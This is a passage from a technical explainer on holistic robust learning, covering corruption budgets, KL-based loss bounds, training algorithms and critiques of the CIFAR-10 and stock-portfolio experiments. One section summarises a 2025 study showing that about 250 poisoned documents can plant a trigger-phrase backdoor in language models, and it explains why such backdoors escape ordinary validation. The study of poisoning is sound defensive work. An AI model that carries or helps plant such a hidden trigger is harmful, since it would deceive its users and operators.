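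The evaluation sample has its own corruption budget, which can differ from the training budget. Suppose a classifier makes 500 errors on 10,000 evaluation points, up to 2 percent of the points may be replacements, and there is no noise. The corruption step adds this 2 percent to the observed error rate of 5 percent, giving 7 percent. For a failure probability of 1 percent, r is log(100)/10,000, or 0.00046, and the forecast is 7.8 percent. With the same errors, the forecast would be the same whether the classifier took two numbers as input or three thousand, and even if its training data were badly poisoned, because it measures whatever classifier the training produced.

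The adversary may know the model and see the clean evaluation points before choosing which to replace. But the model must not have learned anything about those points, and splitting a single corrupted data set into two parts can violate this condition. An adversary who saw the whole set could have hidden information about the evaluation points in the training data, and the model could then do unusually well on those points. An adversary who knows the split can also concentrate the corruption in one part. If the adversary can replace 2 percent of 10,000 points, all 200 replacements may fall among the 1,000 points set aside for evaluation, corrupting 20 percent of them. Collecting the evaluation data after training, from a source that the adversary who corrupted the training data could not see, avoids both problems.

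Chernoff's argument for error counts needs one more step to cover losses that can take any value between 0 and 1. *The KL-UCB Algorithm for Bounded Stochastic Bandits and Beyond* (2011) contains the necessary inequality. If X lies between 0 and 1 and has mean μ, the mean of exp(λX) is at most 1 − μ + μ exp(λ), with equality when X is always 0 or 1. The argument therefore also works for average losses, with the same failure probability of exp(−rn).

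This method treats every loss as if it were as variable as a coin flip. If all the observed losses are 0.30 and r = 0.01, it gives a forecast of 0.367. The full KL forecast uses the whole distribution of losses and adds the worst-case loss as a possible outcome, which gives only 0.307 in this example. *Kullback-Leibler upper confidence bounds for optimal sequential allocation* (2012) uses the same approach for bounded variables that may take infinitely many values.

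The full forecast has a slightly larger failure probability, at most (n + 1) exp(−rn). To see why, write L for the true expected loss, M for the worst-case loss and ℓ_i for the loss at clean point i. The forecast is too low only if, for some λ between 0 and 1, the product over all n points of

1 − λ + λ(M − ℓ_i)/(M − L)

exceeds exp(rn). Each factor has mean 1, so the product has mean 1 for every fixed λ, and so does its average over all λ. The largest product is at most n + 1 times this average, and Markov's inequality gives the bound. At 1,000 samples, making up for the extra factor means raising r from 0.01 to about 0.017, which raises the forecast from 0.307 to 0.312. That is still well below 0.367.

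A separate sample takes data away from training, and its corruption budget needs its own justification. It also certifies only the models that the user evaluates on it. A user who trains 64 versions, as Bennouna and colleagues do in their search over α, r and ε, can evaluate them all on the same sample and pick the best. This adds log 64, or 4.2, to the required rn, and raises the forecast in the 10,000-point example from 7.8 to 8.1 percent. But if the user then trains a 65th version in response to the results, that model depends on the evaluation sample, and certifying it takes new data.

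## Computing the bound and training against it

When the loss only counts errors, we can find the HR loss by solving one equation for an error rate. With graded losses, the HR loss is a maximum over every distribution in the ambiguity set, including continuous ones. Bennouna and Van Parys show that maximizing over a finite list of weights gives the same value.

### From all distributions to a list of weights

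For a fixed model and n observed points, each with weight 1/n, the worst distribution needs only n + 1 locations. These are the most harmful clean point within an allowed shift of each observed point, and one further point where the loss equals the worst-case loss M. The KL step can change the weights or add mass somewhere new, but one extra location is enough because no location has a loss above M.

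Theorem 3.3 therefore expresses the HR loss as the largest possible value of

p_1 ℓ_1 + … + p_n ℓ_n + p_0 M

where ℓ_i is the inflated loss at observed point i. The solver chooses three lists of non-negative numbers: p is the candidate for the clean distribution, q is the candidate for the clean sample, and s is the mass that it treats as replaced. They must satisfy these constraints:

- q_i + s_i = 1/n for every observed point, so each point's weight splits into a part that stays within range and a part that the adversary planted.
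- s_1 + … + s_n ≤ α, which keeps the planted mass within the corruption budget.
- q_0 + q_1 + … + q_n = 1, which forces q_0, the weight on the worst-case point, to equal the total planted mass.
- p_0 + p_1 + … + p_n = 1, so that p is a probability distribution.
- The sum of q_i log(q_i/p_i), from i = 0 to n, is at most r. This is the KL limit.

The objective is linear and the constraints are convex, so standard exponential cone solvers can handle the problem. For these solvers, the KL limit must be written as q_i exp(−t_i/q_i) ≤ p_i for i from 0 to n, with the t_i adding up to at most r. The version printed below the theorem in the paper has the observed weights where q_i should be. That version fits Theorem 3.8, the corresponding result for oblivious adversaries, where the KL step comes first and so starts from the observed weights.

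For the classifier with 50 errors on 1,000 samples, α = 2 percent and r = 0.01, the solution treats 20 correctly classified points as planted. The candidate clean sample then has 93 percent of its weight on correctly classified points, 5 percent on the observed errors and 2 percent on the worst-case point. The KL step changes these weights to 88.8, 8.0 and 3.2 percent, and the last two add up to the HR loss of 11.2 percent.

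### Sorting and a one-variable search

A single model doesn't require a general solver. By Lemma 3.5, the corruption step and the KL step can be done one after the other, and Lemma 3.6 reduces the KL step to a search over one variable. The procedure is:

1. Compute the n inflated losses and the worst-case loss M.
2. Sort the inflated losses, remove a total weight of α from the lowest, and put that weight on M, as for the corruption bound.
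3. With q_i for the resulting weights and ℓ_0 = M, find the minimum over η ≥ M of

η − exp(−r) × G(η), where G(η) = exp(Σ q_i log(η − ℓ_i))

G(η) is the weighted geometric mean of the gaps between η and the losses. Bennouna and Van Parys call the search variable α in this lemma, but this α is unrelated to the corruption budget.

Every η ≥ M gives a valid bound, for a simple reason. Take any distribution P′ within divergence r of the weights q. The average gap under P′ is η minus the expected loss. An arithmetic mean is never smaller than a geometric mean, and applying this to the gap times the ratio of P′ to q gives

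η − (expected loss under P′) ≥ exp(−KL(q‖P′)) × G(η)

The divergence is at most r, so the expected loss is at most η − exp(−r) × G(η). By the lemma, the best choice of η makes this bound equal to the HR loss.

In the running example, G(η) is (η − 1)^0.07 × η^0.93. The minimum is at η = 2.49, where the expression equals 0.112, matching the earlier 11.2 percent. An auditor who receives η = 2.49 along with the reported bound can check the bound with one evaluation. A poor choice of η often loosens the bound only slightly here, to 11.4 percent at η = 2 and 12.6 percent at η = 5, although η = 1 gives a useless 100 percent.

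The lemma also gives a search range, here from 1 to 93.5. The expression is convex in η, so one can check whether it is rising or falling at the midpoint and discard half the range. Fourteen halvings locate the minimum to within 0.01. As r approaches zero, the best η grows without limit, so for r = 0 one should use the corruption bound directly.

The best η also determines the worst distribution, whose weights are

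p_i = q_i × exp(−r) G(η) / (η − ℓ_i)

If these add up to less than 1, the worst-case point gets the remainder. The earlier ten-point example had two inflated losses at each of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5, with M = 1 and α = 0.2. Its corruption bound was 0.48, and with r = 0.01 its HR loss is 0.521. The two points with a loss of 0.1 get no weight. Each point with a loss of 0.2 gets 0.087, each point with a loss of 0.5 gets 0.099, and the worst-case point gets 0.256.

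### One minimisation for training

Training has to find the θ with the lowest HR loss. With Theorem 3.3, this is a minimum over θ of a maximum over weights, which is awkward for a solver. The sorting shortcut is no better, because the order of the losses changes with θ. Theorem 3.4 replaces the inner maximum with an equivalent minimum, called the dual, for r > 0:

HR loss = min over λ ≥ 0, β ≥ 0, η ≥ M of (average of w_i) + λ(r − 1) + βα + η

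Here w_i is the larger of λ log(λ/(η − ℓ_i)) and λ log(λ/(η − M)) − β, where β is the penalty per unit of mass replaced. Point i is worth replacing when the second term is larger. In the running example, λ = 2.378, β = 1.221 and η = 2.49 give 0.112 again.

Training now minimises over θ, λ, β and η together. If the loss is convex in θ, as it is for linear regression with absolute errors, the problem is convex and a solver can find the global optimum. Bennouna and Van Parys conclude that the HR loss is no harder to minimise than the average inflated loss, though strictly this also requires being able to compute M for every θ. It is therefore better to use the dual to train a convex model and sorting to evaluate a finished one.

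### Familiar methods as special cases

Setting some of the parameters to zero turns the HR loss into an existing training objective:

| Noise set N | α | r | What training minimises | Name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero shift only | 0 | 0 | Average loss | Ordinary training |
| Ball of radius ε | 0 | 0 | Average inflated loss | Adversarial training |
| Zero shift only | Positive | 0 | Corruption bound without noise | Total variation robustness |
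| Zero shift only | 0 | Positive | KL forecast | KL robustness |
| Ball of radius ε | 0 | Positive | KL forecast of the inflated losses | Adversarial training with an allowance for sampling error |

In the KL case, if some observed point already has the worst-case loss, the extra weight p_0 is unnecessary and the forecast only reweights the observed points. Otherwise, p_0 guards against bad outcomes missing from the sample. When r shrinks like 1/n, KL robustness approximates the variance penalty described earlier. The KL version has the practical advantage of staying convex for convex losses, while the variance penalty may not.

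For linear models, the inflated loss has an exact formula. Suppose a regression predicts y by θᵀx, the loss is the absolute error, and the inputs may shift by up to ε in Euclidean length. The most harmful shift points along θ or directly against it, and it changes the prediction by ε‖θ‖. The inflated loss is therefore

|θᵀx − y| + ε‖θ‖

as long as the shifted input is a possible data point. With θ = (3, 4) and ε = 0.1, noise adds 0.5 to every loss. Bennouna and Van Parys identify this objective with ridge regression, a standard method that penalises large coefficients. The usual ridge penalty is the squared length of θ, however, so the two are close relatives rather than the same method.

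Linear classifiers with the hinge loss, which penalizes a point for falling short of a margin of 1, give a similar result. Noise raises the required margin to 1 + ε‖θ‖. This is nearly the soft-margin support vector machine, which adds a penalty on θ to the average hinge loss. But here a point well beyond the larger margin adds no loss, while the support vector machine applies its penalty regardless. With a positive α as well, the method resembles the ν-support vector machine, but only if one assumes that the worst-case loss is the same for every classifier. For the hinge loss, the worst case usually grows with θ, so a training objective that omits it is no longer the bound.

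The shape of N determines what the penalty discourages. In a stock portfolio, for example, the loss is the negative of the return. If N allows errors in the individual stocks' recorded returns with a total size of at most ε, the worst case puts the whole error on the largest holding. The inflated loss is then the original loss plus ε times that holding, so minimising it favours spreading the money across stocks.

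### Training a neural network

Neural networks are not convex in θ, so a solver can't find the best model through the dual. Bennouna and colleagues instead modify adversarial training, which updates the network on one small batch of data at a time. For each minibatch, their algorithm does the following:

1. For every point, search for the allowed shift with the highest loss. The search uses projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeatedly moves the input in the direction that raises the loss and pulls it back into N if it leaves.
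2. Record the loss at each shifted point, and use the largest of these as the worst-case loss.
3. Solve the finite problem of Theorem 3.3 for the minibatch to get the weights p.
4. Compute the gradient of the loss at each shifted point, multiply it by that point's weight, and add the results. The point with the highest loss also receives the weight p_0.
5. Move θ a small step against this weighted gradient.

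The algorithm repeats these steps, sometimes several times per minibatch, until training ends. Under suitable conditions, the gradient of a maximum is the gradient of the objective at the maximising choice (Danskin's theorem), so the algorithm can hold the weights fixed in step 4 instead of differentiating through the solver.

The method adds only the calculation of weights to ordinary adversarial training, so the group's software library, *Holistic Robust Neural Networks*, offers it either as a PyTorch loss function or as a set of weights for other frameworks. The library supports noise sets that limit either the Euclidean length of a shift or its largest coordinate.

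Bennouna and colleagues measured these training times, in minutes per epoch (one pass through the training data):

| Network and data | Adversarial training | HR training |
|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network, MNIST digits | 0.28 | 1.30 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 2.60 | 2.75 |
| ResNet-18, Tiny ImageNet | 6.06 | 6.36 |
| EfficientNet, Tiny ImageNet | 39.59 | 40.87 |

HR training takes 3 to 6 percent longer on the larger problems. On MNIST it takes more than four times as long, because the network is so small that solving for the weights takes longer than everything else. The size of the weight problem depends on the minibatch, not on the network or the images. Replacing the general solver with sorting and a one-variable search should reduce the overhead, since the weights can be computed directly from the best η.

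### Where training departs from the theorem

The algorithm approximates the HR loss in several ways. During training, these approximations affect only which model the algorithm selects, and the uniform guarantee covers every model regardless of how it was selected. Reporting the training loss as the bound is a problem, however, because most of the approximations make it too low.

**The search for harmful shifts.** PGD may miss the worst shift, so it gives only a lower bound on the inflated loss. In the running example with noise, 30 correctly classified points were close enough to the decision boundary for an allowed shift to push them across it, and the HR loss was 14.8 percent. If the search finds harmful shifts for only 10 of them, the calculated loss is 12.4 percent. Testing the model with the same search does not reveal this error, because the search can also miss harmful shifts in the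 test data and make the measured test loss too low.

The fix is to replace each inflated loss with a number that provably no allowed shift can exceed. The weights in Theorem 3.3 are never negative, so raising an inflated loss can't lower the result, and the guarantee still holds. For linear models, the formulas above are exact. For a network, one can compute a range of possible values for each unit, layer by layer. If a unit computes 2a − b, and shifts can move a between 0.4 and 0.6 and b between 0.1 and 0.3, its output must lie between 0.5 and 1.1. These ranges tend to widen from layer to layer because they ignore that a single shift must produce all the values at once. The resulting bound is valid but may be much too high, especially for a large network not trained with such bounds in mind.

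**The worst-case loss.** The largest loss in a minibatch can be far below the largest possible loss, or ceiling. In the ten-point example, using the minibatch maximum of 0.5 instead of the ceiling of 1 lowers the HR loss from 0.521 to 0.396. This substitution is useful in training because a constant ceiling has no gradient, whereas the minibatch maximum directs training towards the hardest example, which would receive about 35 percent of the total weight here. An auditor should use the true ceiling to compute the reported bound.

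**Separate weights for each minibatch.** The average of the minibatch HR losses is never above the HR loss of the full data set for the same model, because combining the worst distributions for the minibatches gives a distribution that the full problem also allows. The average can be well below the full HR loss. Suppose there are two minibatches of equal size, one with a loss of 0 at every point and the other with a loss of 1. With α = 0.2, M = 1, no noise and r = 0, their HR losses are 0.2 and 1, which average 0.6. The full data set has an HR loss of 0.7, because the adversary can use its whole budget on the half with zero losses, where it can still raise the loss.

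A running average over an epoch also doesn't describe any one model, because θ changes between minibatches. The auditor should freeze the final model, compute all n inflated losses and solve for the weights once. Most of the computing time goes into bounding the inflated losses, since sorting even a million numbers is fast.

Cross-entropy, the negative-logarithm loss discussed earlier, has no general upper limit, although Bennouna and colleagues train with it and describe it as bounded. For any one network with bounded inputs, the loss does have a maximum, so the theorem can still apply, but the maximum may be large and hard to find. If the maximum is 100, an α of 2 percent can add almost 2 to the bound.

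One remedy is to mix the network's probabilities with a small share of the uniform distribution. With ten classes, a mix of 99 percent network output and 1 percent uniform distribution keeps every probability at or above 0.001 and the loss at or below about 6.9. The guarantee then applies to the mixed predictions. Another option is to train with cross-entropy but report a bound on the error rate, which cannot exceed 1.

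### Auditing a finished network

These repairs make the reported number a correct HR loss, or an upper bound on one. They don't shrink the covering number, so for images the failure probability is still too large to be useful when the HR loss is computed from the training data. The auditor can avoid this by applying the same steps to a separate evaluation sample.

Suppose there are 10,000 evaluation images, of which up to 2 percent may be replacements, and the network must withstand shifts of up to ε at test time. PGD finds 800 images that the network gets wrong, either as they are or after an allowed shift. For another 9,000, a verification method proves that no allowed shift can cause an error. The remaining 200 are undecided, and the auditor must count them as errors.

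The certified inflated error rate is therefore 10 percent, and the corruption step raises it to 12 percent. For a failure probability of 1 percent, r is 0.00046 and the forecast is 13.0 percent. The same calculation with only the 800 known errors gives 10.9 percent. The exact HR loss lies between these two figures, and only the 13.0 percent is safe to report as a guarantee. A better attack can raise the lower figure, and a better verifier can reduce the upper one.

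## Setting the parameters and testing the result

The forecasts so far used given values of α, N and r. A user can derive these values from a threat model, a statement of what an adversary could have done to the data, or try many values and keep those that work best on held-out data. Because the theorems need a threat model and the experiments mostly choose the values using held-out data, the experiments' good results are not by themselves evidence that the bounds hold.

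### Parameters from a threat model

Suppose a firm buys 100,000 labelled records from 50 contractors, 2,000 from each, and believes that at most one contractor is dishonest, so the adversary can replace 2 percent of the data. Each record has one of two labels and two measurements between 0 and 1, which are accurate to within 0.01. Adding a margin δ of 0.03 to both the replaced fraction and the measurement error makes α 5 percent and requires N to contain every shift of up to 0.04 in each measurement.

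The failure probability determines the rate r. The data space and margin are the same as in the earlier two-class example, so a failure probability of 1 percent requires an r of 0.028 for 100,000 records. For a classifier with 5 percent observed errors, the forecast is again 18.6 percent if no record is close to the decision boundary. The firm can set all of these parameters before it looks at the records, so the guarantee holds exactly as stated.

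The margin is the only parameter the firm can choose freely, and trying several needs only a slightly larger rn. To compare ten margins and report the lowest forecast, the firm can give each a failure probability of 0.1 percent, which adds log 10, or about 2.3, to the rn each requires.

The corruption budget is harder to determine. The firm cannot tell from the records alone how many of them an adversary replaced, so it has to get the figure from contracts, access logs or a check against originals. If it compares 460 randomly chosen records with their originals and finds no replacements, it can take 1 percent as the replaced fraction, because with a higher fraction the check would find none less than 1 percent of the time. That 1 percent chance of missing a higher fraction is added to the failure probability of the bound.

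### Parameters from validation

Users often don't know what is wrong with their data, but they can still use validation to choose suitable parameters. Bennouna and colleagues hold out 30 percent of the training data, train a network for each listed combination of α, r and ε, and use the held-out data to choose among them.

Their tests of single parameters on CIFAR-10 show the appeal of choosing parameters by experiment, since the best values would not have followed from a threat model. They flipped between 0 and 25 percent of the training labels at random and trained with values of α from 0 to 0.2. A positive α lowered the test loss, especially when many labels were wrong, but too large an α made the network overcautious and hurt performance. They also trained on random subsets of 5 to 50 percent of the images. In those runs, a positive r reduced both the average test loss and its variation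 between runs, with the largest effect on the smallest subsets.

In such experiments r is a tuning parameter, not a confidence level. With 12,500 training images and r = 0.05, the failure probability for one fixed model would be at most exp(−625), far smaller than anyone needs. For all models at once, the covering constant for images is too large for any r on the list to offset. In practice, a positive r shifts weight towards points with high losses. Bennouna and Van Parys illustrate this with a linear classifier trained on 25 points, most of them from one class. Raising r to 0.5 gives the rare class more weight, which corrects ordinary training's tendency to neglect it.

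The guarantee still covers the model that validation selects, because it covers every model. But reporting the HR loss at the selected parameters can be misleading. If an adversary replaced 2 percent of the records and validation picks α = 0, the reported loss includes no allowance for the replacements. The user can fix this by recomputing the selected model's HR loss with the parameters from the threat model.

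Another option is to restrict the list in advance. Raising α or r, or enlarging N, only adds distributions to the ambiguity set, so it cannot lower the HR loss. If every combination on the list is at least as large as the threat model requires, the smallest one gives a valid bound and the others give bounds at least as high. The user can then choose any of them without lowering the confidence level. The lists in both HR papers include zero for all three parameters, and for that combination the supposed bound is the average training loss.

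### When the validation data are poisoned too

Held-out data usually come from the same source as the training data, so they have the same corruption. Random errors in them do little harm. Suppose 10 percent of the labels in a ten-class problem have been changed to a random other class, and a network's mistakes are spread evenly over the classes. A network with a true error rate of 20 percent then has a validation error of 27.8 percent, and one with a true error rate of 30 percent has a validation error of 36.7 percent. Both validation errors are too high, but the better network still has the lower one.

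An adversary can make the worse network score better on validation data. Suppose 10 percent of all emails come from one sender and are spam, and the adversary has labelled them safe in both the training and the validation data. Network A learns the false pattern and network B does not, and each is wrong on 5 percent of the other emails. On the validation data, A has an error rate of 4.5 percent and B has 14.5 percent, because B's correct answers on that sender's emails count as mistakes. The true error rates are 14.5 percent for A and 4.5 percent for B. Choosing parameters by validation error will therefore favour those that let the network learn the false pattern most fully.

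Applying the corruption bound to the validation data corrects the forecast of the error rate but still leads to the wrong choice between A and B. With α = 10 percent, the bound for A is 14.5 percent, which is exactly its true error rate, and the bound for B is 24.5 percent. The correction adds 10 points to both, so A still looks better.

Even a small corruption budget can change which of two models looks better. An adversary who replaces 2 percent of the validation points can shift the difference between the models' error rates by 4 percentage points, by removing points that only the better model gets right and adding points that only the worse one gets right. If the true error rates are 10 and 13 percent, the observed rates can become 12 and 11 percent.

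A small, hand-checked sample is a better basis for the choice. Suppose the firm sets aside 500 random records, confirms them against the originals, and uses them to compare 64 networks trained on other data. For a failure probability of 1 percent across all 64, r must be 0.0175, and a network with 5 percent errors on the checked records gets a forecast of 10.1 percent. That is below the 18.6 percent from the 100,000 unchecked records, partly because the checked sample needs no corruption budget and partly because it avoids the covering constant.

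### What budget is realistic

If data comes from a few dozen suppliers, one dishonest supplier can control several percent of it. Nobody controls that much of the public web, where developers collect most of the text for training language models. Earlier research on poisoning these models nevertheless assumed that the adversary controlled a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1 percent. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), that would be 260 million poisoned tokens.

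The number of poisoned documents mattered much more than their share of the training text in experiments by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports the results for 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. The researchers hid 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents in the training text to teach the models to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. A hundred documents were too few, but 250 were enough at every model size, even though the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

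For the largest models, those 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016 percent of the training text. The number of poisoned examples also mattered most when the researchers fine-tuned finished models to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger. Further training on clean text weakened a related attack, which made a model switch from English to German. The gibberish attack is simple, and the researchers chose it because they could measure it during training, so subtler behaviour or much larger models may require more than 250 documents.

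If the adversary has a fixed number of documents, α shrinks as the training set grows. If each token counts as a data point and the loss is at most 6.9, the 250 documents add at most about 0.00001 to the corruption bound of the largest model. In the uniform guarantee, even a margin of 0.01 would be more than 6,000 times as large as the budget it is added to.

### Why a tiny budget doesn't settle the matter

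A backdoor attack can succeed even if the bound rises by only 0.00001, because a model that always fails on rare inputs can still have a low expected loss. If the trigger phrase appears in one ordinary input in a million and each failure has a loss of 1, the backdoor adds at most 0.000001 to the expected loss, so even a correct forecast of that loss would not reveal the backdoor.

A backdoored model will also score the same as a clean one on an ordinary validation set with no triggers. The attacker wants the model to behave normally without the trigger, and the poisoned models in Souly and colleagues' experiments did.

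Once the model is in use, the attacker can type the trigger at will, so the inputs no longer follow the clean distribution. If the operator can limit the share of inputs that come from attackers, the forecast can account for them. Suppose the forecast error rate is 7 percent on ordinary inputs, and at most 5 percent of inputs contain a trigger. Counting every input with a trigger as an error raises the forecast to 0.95 × 7 + 5, or about 11.7 percent.

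This still bounds only an average, and a single triggered input may cause serious harm. A trigger phrase is also not the kind of small shift that N usually contains. One could enlarge N to include added phrases, but computing the inflated loss would then require finding or bounding the largest loss over every phrase an attacker might add.

### CIFAR-10 with all three errors

In their main experiments, Bennouna and colleagues tested whether training against the HR loss produces better networks. In each of 10 trials in the hardest setting, they drew a random quarter of the 50,000 training images, flipped 10 percent of the labels at random, trained ResNet-18 networks, and attacked the test images with shifts of up to 0.1 in Euclidean length. Four other settings left out some of these difficulties. The table gives average error rates in percent.

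| Training method | Clean data | Attack | Small sample, wrong labels | Small sample, attack | Small sample, wrong labels, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HR | 9.0 | 18.5 | 25.3 | 33.0 | 36.6 |
| Adversarial training | 10.6 | 20.2 | 30.1 | 33.8 | 40.6 |
| Adversarial training with partition voting | 18.6 | 27.8 | 37.0 | 47.1 | 45.2 |
| Partition voting | 15.6 | 39.2 | 35.4 | 50.3 | 49.6 |
| TRADES | 13.9 | 32.8 | 32.6 | 43.3 | 49.7 |
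| KL robustness | 9.0 | 38.1 | 28.4 | 43.9 | 49.9 |
| Total variation robustness | 9.8 | 40.8 | 25.3 | 43.9 | 50.6 |
| Ordinary training | 9.4 | 35.4 | 28.8 | 43.9 | 52.2 |

Partition voting defends against poisoning by training separate networks on separate parts of the data and combining their predictions by vote. TRADES is a variant of adversarial training that balances accuracy on unaltered images against stability under attack.

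In the hardest setting, HR beats adversarial training by 4 points and ordinary training by more than 15. Its worst trial had an error rate of 38.9 percent, which is below the average for adversarial training, so luck in drawing the samples is unlikely to explain the gap. Bennouna and colleagues write that HR clearly surpasses every rival in every setting, but the table shows two ties. HR equals KL robustness on clean data, and it equals total variation robustness on small samples with wrong labels, where even the worst trials match at 27.1 percent. The second tie probably occurred because validation selected zero for both r and ε, which turns HR into total variation robustness.

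Small gaps in the table mean little. Total variation robustness with α = 0 is ordinary training, and zero was one of the values tried for α, so it should have done about as well as ordinary training when an attack was the only difficulty. Instead, its error rate was 40.8 percent, compared with 35.4 percent for ordinary training. Either validation led to a poor choice of α or the results varied a good deal between training runs. HR's lead of 0.8 points over adversarial training on small samples under attack is much smaller than this 5.4-point gap.

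HR also had a more thorough parameter search. Its parameters were selected by validation from 64 combinations, compared with 12 for adversarial training with partition voting, eight for TRADES, four each for adversarial training, KL and total variation robustness, and three for partition voting alone. Ordinary training had nothing to tune. The final errors come from a separate test set, so the longer list does not bias them directly, but it gave HR more chances to find a good network. The other methods could also have had 64 runs if the learning rate or the length of training had been varied. HR's list also happened to include the true corruption levels, which were 0.1 for both the share of flipped labels and the size of the attack.

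The partition methods were also at a disadvantage because each network in the vote was trained on at most a fifth of an already small sample, or 2,500 images. These methods are meant to certify individual predictions, which average error does not measure.

The biggest limitation is that the experiments poison the data by changing labels at random. A quarter of CIFAR-10 has about 1,250 images of each class. If 10 percent of the labels change at random, about 125 cats get wrong labels, spread over nine other classes, and most cats are still labelled correctly. An adversary who could change the same total number of labels, 1,250, could relabel every cat as a dog. The experiments therefore show that HR copes well with random label errors, but they do not test the adversary that the theorem describes.

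Bennouna and colleagues also used a weaker attack on the test images than is usual for this data set, because stronger attacks caused training to break down when combined with small samples and wrong labels. The search for harmful shifts was coarse, since each of its ten steps was twice as long as the largest allowed shift. A better search would probably raise all the error rates under attack and might change the gaps between them.

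### Robust overfitting

Bennouna and colleagues also tested the allowance for sampling error alone, by setting α = 0 and keeping r positive. They repeated an experiment by Rice, Wong and Kolter, who had found that adversarial training on CIFAR-10 gives worse results if it runs too long. All networks trained for 200 epochs against shifts of up to 8/255 in each pixel value. The table shows the error rate on attacked test images at the end of training and at its lowest point during training.

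| Method | Final error (%) | Best error (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training, stopped early | 46.9 | 46.7 |
| HR | 49.6 | 47.8 |
| TRADES | 52.0 | 48.8 |
| Adversarial training with ℓ1 penalty on the weights | 53.0 | 46.4 |
| Adversarial training | 53.9 | 46.8 |
| Adversarial training with ℓ2 penalty on the weights | 55.2 | 48.6 |

HR removes more than half of the deterioration, and its final network is 4.3 points better than that of adversarial training. The difference in test loss is more striking, as the loss rises steeply in the later epochs of adversarial training but keeps falling throughout under HR. The rise occurs because the network becomes more confident in its mistakes.

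Stopping adversarial training early is still simpler and 2.7 points better. Bennouna and colleagues reply that the best stopping point lies on a steep part of the curve, so it may be hard to find when data are scarce. That is plausible, but this experiment used the full data set, so it doesn't test this. HR also needs tuning, since the user has to choose r.

### Whether the training loss bounded the test loss

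A direct test of the guarantee would count how often the reported bound was too low. Bennouna and colleagues do not give this count. They report that, in the trials that combined wrong labels with an attack, HR's training loss was an upper bound on the test loss "with high probability", unlike the other methods' training losses. In the separate tests with flipped labels, the bound held whenever α was at least about as large as the share of flipped labels, as one would expect from the theory.

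Ten trials are too few to establish that the failure probability is small. A bound that fails a quarter of the time would still hold in all ten independent trials with probability of about 6 percent.

The minibatch shortcuts made the test stricter, because they make the training loss lower than the real HR loss and so more likely to fail as a bound. But the corruption was lenient, since random flips use up the budget α while doing less damage than the bound allows for. An adversary who chose the most harmful replacements would leave a much smaller gap between the training loss and the loss it is meant to bound.

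### A portfolio of stocks

Bennouna and Van Parys also tested the HR loss on a problem where the corruption is unknown: dividing money among S&P 500 stocks to earn a high average return over 30 trading days. They describe selecting 100 stocks, although their appendix lists several hundred. They compared the HR loss with KL robustness, a robust method based on the Wasserstein distance, and two classical methods that weigh average return against a measure of risk. Harry Markowitz's method measures risk by the variance of returns, and mean-CVaR uses the average of the worst fifth of returns.

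The first experiment used a single period, training on 90 days and testing on the next 60, with 2,000 parameter settings for each method. On a plot of return against risk, the best HR portfolios beat nearly all the others. But identifying them required the test results, which investors don't have when they choose parameters. Many HR settings did worse than the other methods.

The more informative test chose the parameters beforehand. In each of 10 trials between May 2021 and December 2022, every method trained on the first 80 percent of the 90 days, kept the setting with the highest average return on the rest, and then trained again on all 90 days. The results over the following 60 days were as follows, in percent:

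| Method | Average return | Average of worst fifth | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| HR | +0.95 | −11.66 | 10.41 |
| Mean-CVaR | +0.15 | −11.53 | 9.53 |
| Wasserstein | −0.08 | −11.26 | 9.25 |
| Markowitz | −0.77 | −12.57 | 9.56 |
| KL robustness | −1.09 | −14.02 | 10.40 |

HR earned the highest return, with slightly worse risk than the next two methods. Every method had the same number of settings here, so one objection to the CIFAR-10 comparison does not apply. But the ranges of those settings were not equivalent. Each of HR's protections could be switched off, while KL robustness had to use an r of at least 0.1, which is already cautious with 90 data points.

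The lead of 0.8 points is small compared with the noise. Each trial started 30 days after the one before, so consecutive test periods overlap by half, and together they cover about 330 trading days, or only 11 separate 30-day periods. With a standard deviation of around 10 percent, the average return of any one portfolio is uncertain by about 3 points. Comparing methods over the same days removes some of this uncertainty, but Bennouna and Van Parys report no standard error for the difference.

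The data points also overlap. Each is a 30-day return that shares 29 days with the next, so only three of the 90 can be chosen without any overlap. The guarantee assumes independent draws, so a failure probability of exp(−90r) is not justified here. The overlap also weakens the validation, because every validation return shares at least 12 days with the last training return.

The bound would have been invalid even with independent data, because the study built the space of possible returns from the observed ones, enlarged by the noise set, much as in the earlier regression example. If a portfolio's worst observed return is −20 percent and there is no noise, an α of 5 percent gives a corruption term of only 1 percentage point. But stocks can lose all their value, so the worst possible return is −100 percent and the term should be 5 points.

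A 2025 version of Bennouna and Van Parys's paper, with Ryan Lucas as a third author, adds tests of neural networks trained on healthcare data with noise, labelling errors and few samples. Lucas also worked on the CIFAR-10 experiments, so all of these tests come from the three researchers who developed the method.

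## Tighter guarantees when clean data are well behaved

The assumption-free corruption bound adds α times the worst-case loss, because every hidden point could have had that loss. The hidden losses are usually smaller, because very high losses tend to be rare. If a loss can reach 6.9 but rarely exceeds 1, an adversary hiding 2 percent of the records will probably not find that many with very high losses. Planted records are also easier to handle when clean losses vary little, because a record that moves the average a long way must lie far from the rest, and the learner can give it less weight.

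To benefit from this, the learner must assume something about P, usually at least that the loss has a standard deviation of at most σ. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, any fraction α of the distribution can then shift the mean by at most σ√α. For α = 2 percent this is 0.14σ, however large the worst-case loss is. A stronger assumption is that the loss has light, or "sub-Gaussian", tails, meaning that large deviations are about as rare as in a normal distribution.

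### The trimmed mean

The simplest estimator that uses such assumptions discards the k smallest and k largest values and averages the rest. The earlier ten losses, two each of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5, average 0.30. If the loss has no upper bound, an adversary can raise that average to 20.2 by replacing the two losses of 0.5 with losses of 100. Discarding the two smallest and two largest values brings the average back to 0.30.

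If the adversary replaces the same two losses with zeros, both the ordinary average and the trimmed mean fall to 0.20. Trimming removes extreme values that the adversary inserts, but it can't recover the original losses. Only the assumption on σ limits how large those losses could have been.

Lugosi and Mendelson (2019), in *Robust multivariate mean estimation*, proved that a variant of the trimmed mean has an error of at most

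C × (σ√α + σ√(log(1/β)/n))

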